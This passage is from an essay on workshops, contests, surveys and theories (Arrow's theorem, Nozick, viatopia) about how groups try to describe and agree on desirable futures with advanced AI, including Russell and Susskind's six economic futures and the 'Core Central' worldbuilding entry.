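| Flexible labour markets | People find work in professions that did not exist before | Retraining, stronger safety nets | The people most likely to lose their jobs are often the worst placed to get new ones |
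| Human-centric AI | Society decides against excessive automation | Taxes on automation where necessary, rewards for technology that complements workers | Developers can't easily tell in advance which technology will help workers and which will replace them |
| Fulfilling jobs | Machines do the dangerous and boring tasks | Stronger unions, more workers on company boards | AI could make jobs worse through surveillance and aggressive targets |
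| Civic empowerment and human flourishing | People have less need to work and spend their time on meaningful unpaid activities | A universal basic income, possibly with conditions such as education | Some people may find life without work meaningless, or lose interest in learning |

These six answers address different questions. The first two concern who owns and controls the wealth, the next three concern jobs, and the last concerns life with few jobs. A country could aim for the first, second and last together, or for the first five.

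Some of these futures are hard to combine, though. In the first, the economy grows tenfold because AI raises productivity, while in the fourth, society holds some automation back. A government that wanted both would have to know how much growth it was giving up to keep people employed, and it might be giving up most of it. The fourth future also depends on a distinction between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, which may not last. A program that helps a junior lawyer draft contracts this year could draft them alone after two upgrades, even if nobody set out to replace the lawyer.

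Catenacci compares the last future to *Star Trek*, with everything free and no need for money. But that future's main policy is a basic income, which people would have no use for if everything were free. The basic income could come first and free goods later, but somebody would still have to decide who gets scarce goods such as houses by the sea. Russell had invited economists to find gaps of this kind.

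Russell and Susskind wrote that none of the six futures was unambiguously achievable or desirable. They also considered the lack of a target one of the greatest obstacles to action, and blamed it partly on how rarely people discuss what they would want. The workshops produced such a discussion but no target, and nobody seems to have asked the participants to vote for one.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, later made an audio version of Russell and Susskind's report, with a warning that the report predates ChatGPT. The report relied on a survey in which the median expert gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years. ChatGPT seems to have moved such predictions earlier, which makes it more urgent to describe a desirable future.

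### Where the participants split

The deepest disagreement was about work. One group thought people freed from jobs could explore, improve themselves, volunteer or do whatever else they found satisfying. Its members usually supported a basic income, and admitted that schools hardly prepare anyone to shape a life without economic constraints.

The other camp saw a basic income as an admission of failure, because it assumes that most people will have nothing of economic value to contribute. Its members expected work to remain in services that only humans can provide, or that people prefer to get from humans, such as therapy, tutoring, life coaching and building communities. Russell and Susskind did not report how many people were in each camp, or whether economists and novelists tended to be in different camps.

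Russell leaned towards the second camp. According to a summary of The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), he too called a basic income an admission of failure. In the earlier podcast, he argued that people have a natural advantage in understanding one another, because anyone who has hit a thumb with a hammer knows what it is like for somebody else. But he saw that this advantage alone doesn't pay well. Parents care more about their children than about a broken leg, yet they pay a babysitter about $5 an hour and a surgeon $5,000. He explained that the surgeon knows how to fix a leg, whereas nobody has a comparable science of how to bring up a child or improve a life. He therefore wanted research and education to turn towards the human sciences, and expected this to take a long time.

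Surgeons can charge what they do partly because of their knowledge and partly because few people complete the long training. If hundreds of millions of displaced workers trained as tutors and coaches, their pay could fall even if they were very good at the work. Their customers would also need an income, and many of those customers would be other tutors and coaches.

A second dispute was about whether mass unemployment is possible. Many economists, Russell said, still stress compensating effects. When a machine does one job more cheaply, society becomes richer, people spend the savings on other things, and workers move to the jobs that produce them. This has happened many times, but it requires jobs that machines are not doing. Russell asked his listeners to imagine that everyone on Earth had a twin who was more cheerful, less hungover and willing to work for nothing, and he thought that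 nobody would then keep a job.

An economist could reply that people would still find work if the machines were scarce, because their owners would use them only where they were most valuable. That reply doesn't apply to the twins, since there is one for every worker and they cost nothing. So the dispute depends partly on how cheap and plentiful the machines become, a factual question that a workshop can't settle. Whether a life without paid work would be good for people is an even harder question, and people disagree about it for reasons that go well beyond economics.

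Both camps wanted a radical change in education and science, and Russell and Susskind added that society must distribute the gains from automation fairly. These conclusions would probably have survived an Asilomar vote. Under its 90 per cent rule, either camp could have blocked the other's future with just over a tenth of the votes, and the final text might have been only two sentences, about education and fairness. The contributors instead printed six futures, which kept the disagreement visible and preserved policies specific enough to argue about.

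### One object, several uses

Both camps could sign the same sentence about education while wanting different curricula. The first wanted schools to teach people how to live well without a job, and the second wanted schools to train people for jobs in personal services.

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer called things that work like this "boundary objects" in *Institutional Ecology, "Translations" and Boundary Objects* (1989). A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, and stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. Star and Griesemer studied the first decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, where the patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to preserve a record of a vanishing California, the director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for his theories about environment and evolution, and trappers wanted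 to be paid.

Grinnell, Alexander and the trappers never had to agree on what the museum was for. Grinnell gave the collectors standard methods and forms for recording where and when they had found an animal. A properly labelled specimen earned the trapper a fee, preserved a piece of natural heritage for Alexander and gave Grinnell evidence. The example shows how people can cooperate before they reach a consensus, or without ever reaching one.

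The blank slides in the 2020 workshop resembled Grinnell's forms. A novelist could fill in the four headlines as a plot and an economist as a sequence of policy reforms, and the organisers could still compare the results. The six futures are also boundary objects. One reader can treat "Shared economic prosperity" as a tax model and another can treat it as the setting of a film.

Unlike a boundary object, a lexicon like the summit's tries to give everyone the same meaning before they start. That is safer when people have to build one thing together. Boundary objects work well while the groups can work separately, but are much less useful when somebody has to make a single decision. For example, a ministry with money for one new curriculum needs more than an agreement that education should change.

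### Seven academics and one world

The Cambridge team behind "Core Central", from the 2022 contest, had to submit one timeline and one set of answers, so it could not leave its choices open in this way. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) names the team's seven members, who had guidance from a wider group of colleagues. Introducing its podcast episode about the team, the Future of Life Institute said the members had to work out how to agree on a single world as they went along. It also thought their informal process had made the result realistically messy.

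Their world has a supercomputer called Core Central, buried in an unclaimed part of Antarctica. It directs continental and regional Cores, which run much of the administration below them, and specialised Cores for particular parts of society. All these Cores are largely autonomous, because no single machine could process everything or communicate quickly enough. Most people rarely notice the system and deal instead with Avatars, friendly and often embodied AI characters who work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. The team called it a paradox that society is becoming more centralised yet in many ways more decentralised than ever.

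The approach to government in "Core Central" may be a subtle idea, a compromise between team members who wanted central coordination and others who wanted local control, or both. Readers can see from the six economic futures that the participants disagreed about work, but they can't tell from "Core Central" who conceded what to whom.

The team's hardest disagreement was over whose values the AI should follow. They handled it by inventing a United Nations agency, the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, whose officers make sure that Core Central considers many cultures and values in its decisions. The seven team members could therefore agree that someone should keep asking which values are right without having to agree on the answer themselves.

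But the agency has weaknesses that a red team would probably target. It regulates AI systems, but an AI system founded it. Some of its officers are Avatars, which constantly receive instructions from the Cores. The human staff would need a way to find out whether these officers were inspecting Core Central or obeying it.

Seven colleagues from one university are also a much less mixed group than 150 economists, novelists and computer scientists, and they had a deadline and a prize to help them compromise. Their success is evidence that a small group of specialists can produce one detailed world, but only weak evidence that a large and varied group could.

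### The film competition

In October 2020 Russell and Bouée reported that the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that runs large prize competitions, was organising a short-film contest alongside the workshops. Entrants from around the world would show their ideas for a future economy, and the workshop designers expected the contest to use the scenarios on their slides.

The contest seems never to have taken place. XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* announced a $3.5 million film prize in 2026 and presented it as the first time the foundation had applied its competition model to storytelling. The foundation probably wouldn't have said this if it had run a film contest five years earlier.

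The new Future Vision XPRIZE, backed by Google, asks for hopeful science fiction as a three-minute trailer or short film. According to Fortune (2026), five finalists receive $100,000 each, and the winner gets a further $2.5 million to make a full-length film. Another $500,000 is for prizes that the organisers had not yet announced. Many more people will watch a film than read a report by the World Economic Forum, but three minutes is not long to explain how people would pay for basic needs.

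### After 2021

Russell had still not found the description he was looking for by December 2025. "We don't have a model for a functioning society where almost everyone does nothing", he said on The Diary Of A CEO, or at least nothing of economic value. He added that such a society was not impossible, but nobody knew what it looked like. He wasn't talking about his workshops, but he had asked more than 150 people there to imagine something close to this, and he evidently didn't think they had fully described it.

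Later organisers have often made the question narrower. Threshold 2030, a two-day conference in Boston in October 2024, brought together about 30 economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters. Its hosts, the research group Convergence Analysis, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, published the results the following year. The participants worked from scenarios of how capable AI might be in 2030. They described the economic effects, drew cause-and-effect diagrams, and proposed forecasting questions. Diagrams are useful for handling disagreement because two economists who predict different wages can look for the arrow on which they differ. The conference covered what could happen but not what people would want.

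Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria, a workshop held in Vancouver in July 2025, had a sceptical subtitle, "Are there any good ones?" Its organisers included researchers who had argued that people could lose influence gradually, without any AI revolt, as companies and governments stopped needing their labour. An equilibrium is a state of affairs that persists because nobody with the power to change it has a reason to do so. A good world therefore also has to be one that people and institutions would keep going, which is the test Russell's economists had applied to science fiction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised this worry in his talk, "Can goodness compete?" The workshop consisted mainly of talks, so speakers could disagree without having to draft anything together.

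In 2026, the 23-member Sociotechnical Grand Challenges Coalition produced a common text, *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. Weyl, Evans and White wrote it with the coalition's contributions and support. The members came from AI research, social science, government, industry, philanthropy and civil society, and from different regions and political camps. The text lists 12 areas in which society must prepare for AI, including privacy, education, courts and job transitions.

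This text is far more specific than the Asilomar principles. It recommends, for example, credentials that let people prove they are human without revealing who they are, and royalties for people whose work is used to train AI models. Its short horizon probably made agreement easier. The coalition asked what institutions people need over the next ten years, so it could plan for workers changing jobs without deciding whether anyone should have a job in the long run.

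Weyl and his co-authors also argue that such groups fail because experts from different fields who meet over a new problem often discover that they disagree about what the problem is. They clash over what counts as evidence, whose expertise matters and what success would look like. Their example is the "smart cities" movement of the 2010s, in which coalitions of policymakers, technologists and planners mostly struggled to deliver what they had promised. They argue that experts who had committed to promoting a vision found it harder to learn from what went wrong.

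One remedy they discuss is Pol.is, a program that Taiwanese civic groups used for public consultations. People vote on short statements, and the program groups voters with similar opinions into clusters. It then identifies "bridging statements" that win support across clusters that otherwise disagree. This would fix one fault in a simple 90 per cent rule. In a group of 92 technologists and 8 economists, a statement could pass under that rule even if every economist rejected it. It would not count as a bridging statement, provided the economists formed their own cluster.

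Weyl and colleagues write that their coalition reached its shared view "with the help of AI". They do not describe what the AI did, how the members settled their differences or which proposals they dropped, so another group could reuse their conclusions more easily than their method.

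## Why people disagree about the ideal world

Participants at Asilomar reached 90 per cent agreement on sentences that left the details open, and Positive AI Economic Futures presents six futures instead of choosing one. People disagree about whether a single ideal would be better. Max Tegmark thinks humanity needs a shared positive vision, the clearer the better. Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, who was to help lead the red-team session at the 2019 summit, thinks people should not settle on one conception of the good. Both explained their reasons on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in December 2018, but Ariel Conn interviewed them separately and combined the interviews into one episode, so neither responded to the other.

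### Did a vision unite Germany?

Tegmark called it a well-known historical fact that people collaborate better once they share a positive vision. He said Silicon Valley is in California rather than in another country because President Kennedy's vision of going to space led to huge investments in research and gave the United States the best universities. He also credited positive visions with unifying Germany and Italy, and with keeping the American states from fighting more civil wars. He wanted a vision for the whole planet in which every country gets richer. He feared that people who think only about how their neighbours might harm them will cause the war they expect.

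When Kennedy proposed the moon landing in May 1961, Hewlett-Packard had been in Palo Alto for more than 20 years. Fairchild Semiconductor, whose former employees founded many of Silicon Valley's chip companies, had been in the area for more than three. NASA did help the chip industry by buying early chips when they were still expensive, but so did the Air Force, which needed them for missiles. Kennedy's vision also covered the whole country, so it can't explain why the companies gathered in California and not in Ohio. Americans shared the goal partly because they wanted to beat the Soviet Union, which makes Apollo an awkward model for cooperation between the United States and China.

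In Germany, the vision of a united country came decades before the cooperation. An elected assembly in Frankfurt wrote a constitution in 1849, but the king of Prussia refused the crown and the project collapsed. Unification followed in 1871, after Prussia had won wars against Denmark, Austria and France. National feeling probably made it easier for the southern states to join, but it had also existed in 1849, before Prussia's victories, when unification failed. German nationalists also disagreed about whether the country should include the German-speaking parts of Austria, until Prussia settled the question by defeating Austria in 1866.

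Italian nationalists had a similar dispute. Giuseppe Mazzini wanted a republic, but Piedmont's government united Italy as a kingdom through war, diplomacy and votes. In the United States, the founders agreed on a constitution partly by leaving slavery unresolved. The states later fought a war that killed more than 600,000 people, and the Union's military victory settled whether a state could leave.

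Tegmark chose his four examples knowing that they had succeeded. To find out whether shared visions cause cooperation, one would also need to look at shared visions that failed, such as Frankfurt's, and at cooperation without a shared vision. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer because they were afraid of losing it, and they did not have to agree about the ideal society. So a shared vision is neither enough for cooperation nor always necessary. It may still make cooperation more likely, which is all Tegmark's argument requires, but his examples don't show by how much.

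### Duettmann's case for leaving the question open

Duettmann's main reason for caution is that morals change. Most people now reject many things that people considered moral a century ago, and she expects people a century from now to say the same about us. On the same podcast, Anthony Aguirre pointed out that societies fully accepted slavery and the subjugation of women for a very long time, and predicted that in 100 or 200 years people will find it crazy that anyone ate meat. Kind, well-educated experts describing an ideal world in 1750 would probably have included some practices that horrify us. If machines had let them enforce that ideal for ever, nobody could have corrected it.

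She also expects minds unlike ours. She mentions "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they had more time to think and were more like the people they wished to be. Duettmann thinks this might work for a few basic human values, such as caring about family, because humans share an evolutionary history. An artificial mind with a different starting point could reflect for as long and still want something else.

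Her alternative is a "voluntary world", in which humans and other minds pursue their own interests by cooperating freely. She was writing a book about this with Mark Miller and Christine Peterson. She thinks civilisation already tends, imperfectly, to follow "pareto-preferred paths", meaning changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

This leaves open who counts and who owns what at the start. People made voluntary contracts in 1750, but an enslaved person had no right to refuse, and a married woman in England generally couldn't make a contract in her own name. A framework for cooperation can therefore include the moral errors of its time, just as a detailed ideal can. Pareto's standard also protects whoever is already rich. If a few companies owned nearly everything in 2045, a tax to feed everyone else would make the companies' owners worse off and so fail the test. The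 Windfall Clause would pass more easily, because companies sign it before they have the money.

Tegmark and Duettmann disagree less than it first appears. His vision of countries collaborating and all getting richer is vague enough to be compatible with her voluntary world, and she also wants more positive visions, provided there are many of them. They would be more likely to disagree about decisions that bind everybody, such as whether anyone should be allowed to build AGI.

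### Facts, values and the guest list

People who argue about the best world with AI often disagree about several things at once. John Burden, a member of the "Core Central" team, told the Future of Life Institute why people might want only one AGI. Two powerful systems that both meant to help humanity could have slightly different priorities and end up in a power struggle, as countries do. Someone who prefers many local systems may not believe this. Researchers could gather evidence on this factual question by studying how AI systems with different goals behave towards each other.

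Disagreements about values remain even when both sides accept the same facts. Suppose everyone knew that a central AGI would prevent more child deaths than communities that made their own decisions could. Some would choose the AGI and others the communities, and no experiment could show that either group was mistaken.

The result also depends on whose views the organisers count, and how. Burden thought that people in a small nation might welcome a central system that represented their wishes, while people in a historically powerful one could lose their relative position. Tuvalu would have as much say as India if each country had one vote, but almost none if each person had one.

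A facilitator can often separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values by asking what would change somebody's mind. For instance, they could ask a supporter of "Core Central" whether they would still want only one AGI if they learned that two could coexist peacefully. If not, forecasters and engineers may be able to help resolve the disagreement. The question doesn't always work, because people sometimes choose their facts to suit their values and raise a new factual objection after each answer.

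### A vote that goes round in circles

Even with the facts agreed and the guest list fixed, a group may have no favourite world. Suppose 100 delegates have to recommend a Tool AI world, a decentralised world along the lines of d/acc, or a world run by a central AGI. They belong to three invented groups:

| What the group cares about most | Delegates | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
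| Human control | 40 | Tool AI | Decentralised | Central AGI |
| Spreading power | 35 | Decentralised | Central AGI | Tool AI |
| Ending poverty and disease quickly | 25 | Central AGI | Tool AI | Decentralised |

Delegates also have reasons for their second choices. Delegates who want to spread power expect a few companies to own the best tools, and think a central AGI would at least treat everybody alike. Those who want to end poverty quickly fear that a decentralised world would leave poor regions without outside help.

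The delegates now vote on the worlds two at a time:

- Tool AI beats the decentralised world by 65 to 35.
- The decentralised world beats the central AGI by 75 to 25.
- The central AGI beats Tool AI by 60 to 40.

Whichever world the delegates pick, at least 60 of them would prefer one of the others. Each delegate ranks the worlds consistently, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this problem in 1785.

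A chair who knows the delegates' rankings can choose the result of such a meeting by choosing the order of the votes. If the delegates first choose between Tool AI and the decentralised world, they pick Tool AI, then reject it in favour of the central AGI. If they start with the decentralised world and the central AGI, they pick the decentralised world, then reject it in favour of Tool AI. The world left out of the first vote always wins the second.

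The organisers can also decide the result by choosing whom to invite. If they invited 25 more delegates who care most about human control, that group would have 65 of 125 votes, so Tool AI would win every time and the circle would disappear without anyone having changed their mind.

### What Arrow's theorem adds

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn individual rankings into a ranking for the whole group, and asked for a rule that meets these conditions:

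- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always gives the group a consistent ranking, without circles.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

With three or more options, no rule can meet all of these conditions. A points system shows how one can fail. If each delegate gives two points to a first choice and one to a second, the decentralised world wins with 110 points, followed by Tool AI with 105 and the central AGI with 85, and the ranking contains no circle.

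Suppose the delegates who want to spread power learn that in the Tool AI world, regional funds would own robot fleets and pay dividends to citizens. They still rank the decentralised world first, but they move Tool AI from last place to second. Tool AI rises to 140 points and wins. No delegate has changed how they rank Tool AI against the decentralised world, yet the group's ranking of the two has reversed, which breaks the fourth condition.

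Arrow's theorem shows only that every rule fails for some possible set of rankings, not for every set. It doesn't prove that a group can't want anything, although people sometimes cite it that way. The news about the robot funds would also have ended the circle under majority voting, because Tool AI would then beat the decentralised world by 65 to 35 and the central AGI by 75 to 25.

Another economist, Duncan Black, found a condition that rules out circles. If people can arrange the options along a line, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting produces a winner (apart from ties). With three options, this means there is one that nobody ranks last. In the original table, every world was somebody's last choice. A facilitator should therefore ask people which worlds they could tolerate as well as which one they like most.

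Arrow's proof also assumes that people rank the options, which leaves out how strongly they feel. Delegates could instead rate each world from 0 to 10. The theorem wouldn't apply, but nobody can check that one person's 8 means the same as another's, and a shrewd delegate will give a 0 to every world except their favorite.

Finally, the theorem assumes a fixed list of options, but worldbuilders can add to it. They might write a fourth world that uses only Tool AI until inspectors can verify that a more powerful system is safe, and in which local communities own most of the tools. This world could beat the other three, or it could become part of the circle in which each world loses to another.

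### What people say they want

There is little data on how people rate whole worlds. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed a survey he had run a few years earlier. He had collected descriptions of utopias from existing books, written some himself, and asked several hundred people online to rate the most appealing ones on a five-point scale. No utopia averaged 4 or higher.

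Single features scored much higher than whole utopias. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored at least 4.5. The lower averages for whole utopias are hard to interpret, though. An average of 3.5 could mean that everyone found a utopia fairly good, or it could mean that half gave it 5 and half gave it 2, which would be a serious disagreement.

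In the highest-scoring utopia, people could do whatever they wanted unless they interfered with somebody else's life. Everyone also had strong friendships and could afford anything they wanted, so it is hard to know what people were rating. However, a version without the happiness, wealth and fulfilment still came third. Karnofsky had not expected freedom to do so well, because his respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. A utopia he wrote that centred on government "performed horribly".

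He suspects that utopias score badly partly because they are hard to describe. They sound dull because nobody has problems, homogeneous because a writer can show only a few ways of life, and alien because so much is unfamiliar. He gives the example of *Walden Two*, B.F. Skinner's novel about a community where people work four hours a day and have plenty of time for music and tennis. When he read a summary of the novel, each sentence sounded like an improvement, but he couldn't help picturing fake smiles, even before he reached the part where members consider it taboo to thank one another.

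This is a problem for worldbuilders, whose method depends on detail. It also means people may reject a description of a world they would enjoy living in. Karnofsky points out that today's world would probably sound like a dystopia to most people from 1,000 years ago.

The Future of Life Institute's 2017 survey was far larger. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) charts the answers of the first 14,866 people to take an online questionnaire accompanying Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. The questionnaire asked whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious, and whether life should spread into the cosmos.

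Respondents also chose among 12 scenarios summarised in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017). In "Libertarian Utopia", property rights allow humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences to live together peacefully. In "Benevolent Dictator", an AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve.

Anyone could take this survey, and people who look for a questionnaire about superintelligence are unlikely to be typical. Its 14,866 respondents therefore can't be treated as a random sample, which at that size would have a margin of error below one percentage point. Knowing only each person's favourite of 12 scenarios is also too little to tell whether a common vision is possible, because one scenario could lead with 15 per cent of the votes while the other 85 per cent of respondents detested it.

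Pollsters have since used more representative samples, but have mostly asked about regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development, similar to the oversight of medicines. A majority did not support developing human-level AI until it was proven safe and controllable.

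The Institute campaigns for such rules, so it has an interest in the result, but small changes in wording probably wouldn't reverse a three-quarters majority. The answers don't show which world Americans want, because people who prefer Tool AI for ever could give the same answers as people who want a central AGI as soon as it is safe.

In most surveys the organisers write the options, but *Polis 2.0* (Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill) let participants write their own. It used Pol.is, the program that looks for statements with support across opposing groups, to ask more than 1,000 Americans about AI. The organisers supplied about 150 statements, and participants added about 1,000. They recruited people to match the population on characteristics such as gender, region and income, though the sample had slightly too many Democrats and too few people under 25.

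The participants cast 87,317 votes, an average of 77 each, so a typical participant voted on only about 7 per cent of the statements. Each statement received about 76 votes on average, so the measured support for any one of them could easily be off by ten percentage points. Human moderators also removed some 300 other comments, perhaps for good reasons, so they too had some influence over which futures people could vote for.

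The organiser of another planned survey wanted to find out how people trade goals and risks against one another, which is closer to what the three groups of delegates had to do. *Call for submissions: choice of futures survey questions*, the organiser's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that if members of the public don't state their preferences, they give up their say to corporations, wealthy interest groups and technocrats. The post asked readers with unusual ideas about utopia to suggest goals and risks for the survey. Their suggestions could include options that pollsters would miss, but forum readers aren't a cross-section of the public either.

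### Many utopias behind many doors

Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several ways for people to live together or make progress without agreeing on an ideal. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) proposes a framework for many utopias instead of one. People form communities with whatever rules they like, and anyone who is unhappy can leave to join or start another. A minimal state protects individual rights and enforces contracts. Duettmann's voluntary world is very similar.

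Karnofsky imagined a version for people who live as software. Everyone starts in a waiting room with four doors. The first leads to today's world without problems such as disease, hunger and racism, and the second to constant pleasure. The third leads to a world where people make and enjoy extraordinarily ambitious art, games and science, but still have careers, rivalries and disappointments. The fourth is similar but calmer, because people have learnt to suffer less when they fail. Anyone can design a new world and add a door that leads to it.

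People also choose how they will reconsider. They might remember the waiting room and return whenever they want, or forget it and return automatically after ten years. Karnofsky found this more satisfying than any of the four worlds, although elsewhere he notes that a utopia built on choice is hard to picture and so not very compelling.

Letting each community build its own ideal world works only if no community endangers the others. A community that raises its children in an unusual way mostly affects its own members, but one that loses control of an AGI could endanger everyone. The delegates who want a Tool AI world can't have it safely if a neighboring community is building agents. Somebody would have to police all the communities, and nobody could leave the policed area.

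Nozick's defenders could reply that people would have much less to agree on, since they would need a common policy only for dangers that cross borders. But many of the most important choices about AI involve such dangers.

### Agreeing without the reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that people often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. He called these "incompletely theorised agreements". Judges on a panel may all think the same side should win a case while holding different theories of law, so they write a narrow judgment that leaves the theories out. Sunstein was especially interested in agreement on particular cases, whereas the Asilomar participants agreed on general principles and left open how to apply them to particular cases.

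Earth 2045's rule against machines that deceptively impersonate humans would suit this approach. One delegate might support it because lying is wrong, another because fraud is expensive, and a third because she dislikes machines taking part in human relationships at all. They can pass the law without agreeing on the reasons for it.

A widower then orders a machine that speaks in his late wife's voice. The first two delegates don't object, because he knows it is a machine and nobody is defrauding him, but the third is appalled. The delegates had different purposes in mind when they agreed on the rule, so they disagree about how to extend it.

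Sunstein's approach also works better for decisions that people can revisit. A court can correct a bad judgment in a later case, but a society that hands its government to a central AGI might not be able to reverse that decision.

### A place on the way

The philosopher William MacAskill accepts that nobody knows what the best future looks like but still wants something to aim for. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he complains that almost no one has a positive vision for what comes after superintelligence. He argues that the transition will be too large and fast for people to manage by improvising, and that without a goal they will get whatever markets and competition between states produce.

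His proposal is "viatopia" (roughly, "by way of this place"), a halfway stage at which society is "on track" for something close to the best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. The idea develops the reply to the LessWrong commenter, which was that people could aim first for a good intermediate state.

People can often recognise a good intermediate state without knowing what final state they want. A school-leaver who doesn't know what career they want still has reason to learn to read contracts and stay out of debt. Similarly, the three groups of delegates could all want a society without nuclear war, where people can discover and correct their mistakes and no small group has seized power.

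People who want different futures may disagree about whether a society is "on track". Someone who considers a central AGI the best future may think a society of independent communities is heading the wrong way, because the communities would become harder to unite each year, while someone who wants independence will see the same society as a success. Judging whether people are keeping the right options open requires at least some idea of which options are good.

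Waiting can also do harm. If a powerful AI could cure a disease, people who have the disease would stay sick or die while the rest of humanity reflected, so they have a strong interest in how long the reflection lasts.

According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill thinks it is unclear how much anyone can do to make the future flourish, rather than just prevent disaster, and he calls this the strongest argument against his wider approach. Even so, viatopia gives a mixed group a more manageable task than the ideal world does. The group could list irreversible decisions and try to postpone them.

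### Who gets to imagine the future

Most of the organisers of these exercises, and most of the known speakers and players, came from a few wealthy countries. Critics have reason to worry that such people will mistake their own preferences for humanity's. A guest on the Future of Life Institute's episode about "Core Central" complained that many people associate optimism about AI with a certain kind of Silicon Valley libertarianism, which the guest called "a very monolithic vision". The guest wanted more pluralistic accounts of how AI could make the world better.

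The futurist Monika Bielskyte objects to utopias because, as she told Salon in 2023, marginalised people "literally don't exist" in them. She developed a framework called Protopia Futures as an inclusive alternative to both utopia and dystopia.

Many utopias leave some people out, sometimes with good intentions. A writer who imagines a world without disability may think only of the suffering it would end, while a deaf reader whose friends all use sign language may notice that her community is gone. Someone is more likely to raise this if a summit invites a more representative group, but that person would also need enough influence to change the text.

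The organisers were aware of the problem. On the 2018 podcast, Conn said that bringing in more diverse voices sounds nice in theory but is incredibly hard in practice. Gaia Dempsey replied that the summit would include people from many disciplines and make space for different cultural perspectives on ethics. But it is easier to gather people from different disciplines than from different countries or income groups, and a philosopher and a geneticist from the same university may want similar worlds.

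The 2022 contest is a better reply, since it attracted people from 44 countries and a team in Nairobi won a prize. But the Future of Life Institute wrote the ground rules, which let entrants decide what Africa would be like in 2045 but not whether the world was better off without AGI.

Defenders can also point out that nobody has to follow a vision, and that anyone who dislikes Earth 2045 can write another. But not everyone has a prize fund or a podcast to promote their version, and lawmakers who want ideas will tend to use the ones they have heard of. Polls could correct this imbalance a little, but so far the larger ones described here have either sampled only Americans, about 4 per cent of humanity, or accepted anyone who found the web page.

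Karnofsky found that people readily agree on ending hunger and violence. If that holds across countries, it matters much less who writes those parts of a vision than who decides what people should do once they are fed and safe, and who runs the machines. Organisers could test how much the choice of writers matters by asking a group in Lagos or Delhi to write the starting premises and a group in California to fill in the world.

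## Effects on judgement and motivation

Building a world could be worthwhile even if nobody ever lives in it, provided that it changes how the builders think or what they do afterwards. In a podcast episode about the 2022 contest, Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova of the Future of Life Institute made four claims of this kind:

- People consider more options. If they start from the present, they tend to imagine small changes to it, whereas a jump to 2045 frees them to consider a very different world.
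- They discover hidden connections. When a character gets into a self-driving car after drinking, the writer has to decide who owns the car and whether it spies on its passengers.
- They gain a goal to plan from. Aguirre expected the real 2045 to differ from any of the worlds, but thought that a society with a goal will get closer to it than one without.
- They become more motivated. Yelizarova thought people would work towards the future more readily if they had seen fewer dystopias.

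Aguirre's evidence was the idea of an AI assistant with a legal duty to act in its owner's interest, which he credited to the 2019 summit. He doubted that he and his colleagues would have thought along those lines without the worldbuilding. But these assistants were already in the reading that participants received beforehand, so the idea may have come from the few people who wrote the premises rather than from the summit itself. He also can't know what the same people would have come up with at an ordinary meeting.

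The organisers relied on examples like this one and on enthusiastic feedback in their public accounts of the summit, the 2020 workshop and the contest, not on comparisons with people who had spent the time differently. Psychologists and management researchers have made such comparisons for related activities, including planning with business scenarios, imagining an election result and writing about a utopia. Their results support some of the organisers' claims but also suggest that worldbuilding could make people worse at judging what is likely.

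### Planning with several futures

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the students' framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same facts are described. For example, an operation sounds better when it is described as having a 90 per cent survival rate than a 10 per cent death rate. Scenario planning also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. However, the students rated that quality themselves, and people who have just used an elaborate method may feel that they decided well even if they didn't.

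A game's score is a relatively objective measure. *Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a business simulation in which players had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Players who analysed several scenarios found it easier to switch, because the analysis helped them believe in a new strategy. This supports the claim about options. But the game rewarded switching, so a method that merely made people restless would also have seemed effective. A player whose old strategy still worked might have done better without the scenarios.

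The most realistic study comes from American transport planning. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports on three one-day workshops that the researchers ran for a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency. The participants, who included transport executives, company owners and government planners, judged investments such as roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. They knew that the agencies would consider their answers.

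Each expert filled in a questionnaire a few days before the workshop, then received a detailed description of one of three or four futures. The researchers assigned the futures at random, while keeping the mix of professions similar across groups. In the morning, the experts met others with the same future, watched a video about it and discussed what it would mean for the region. They used poker chips to divide 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be, and vetoed between one and three as wasteful. Then they answered the questionnaire again. After lunch, everyone saw all the futures, heard how the other groups had voted and answered the questionnaire a third time.

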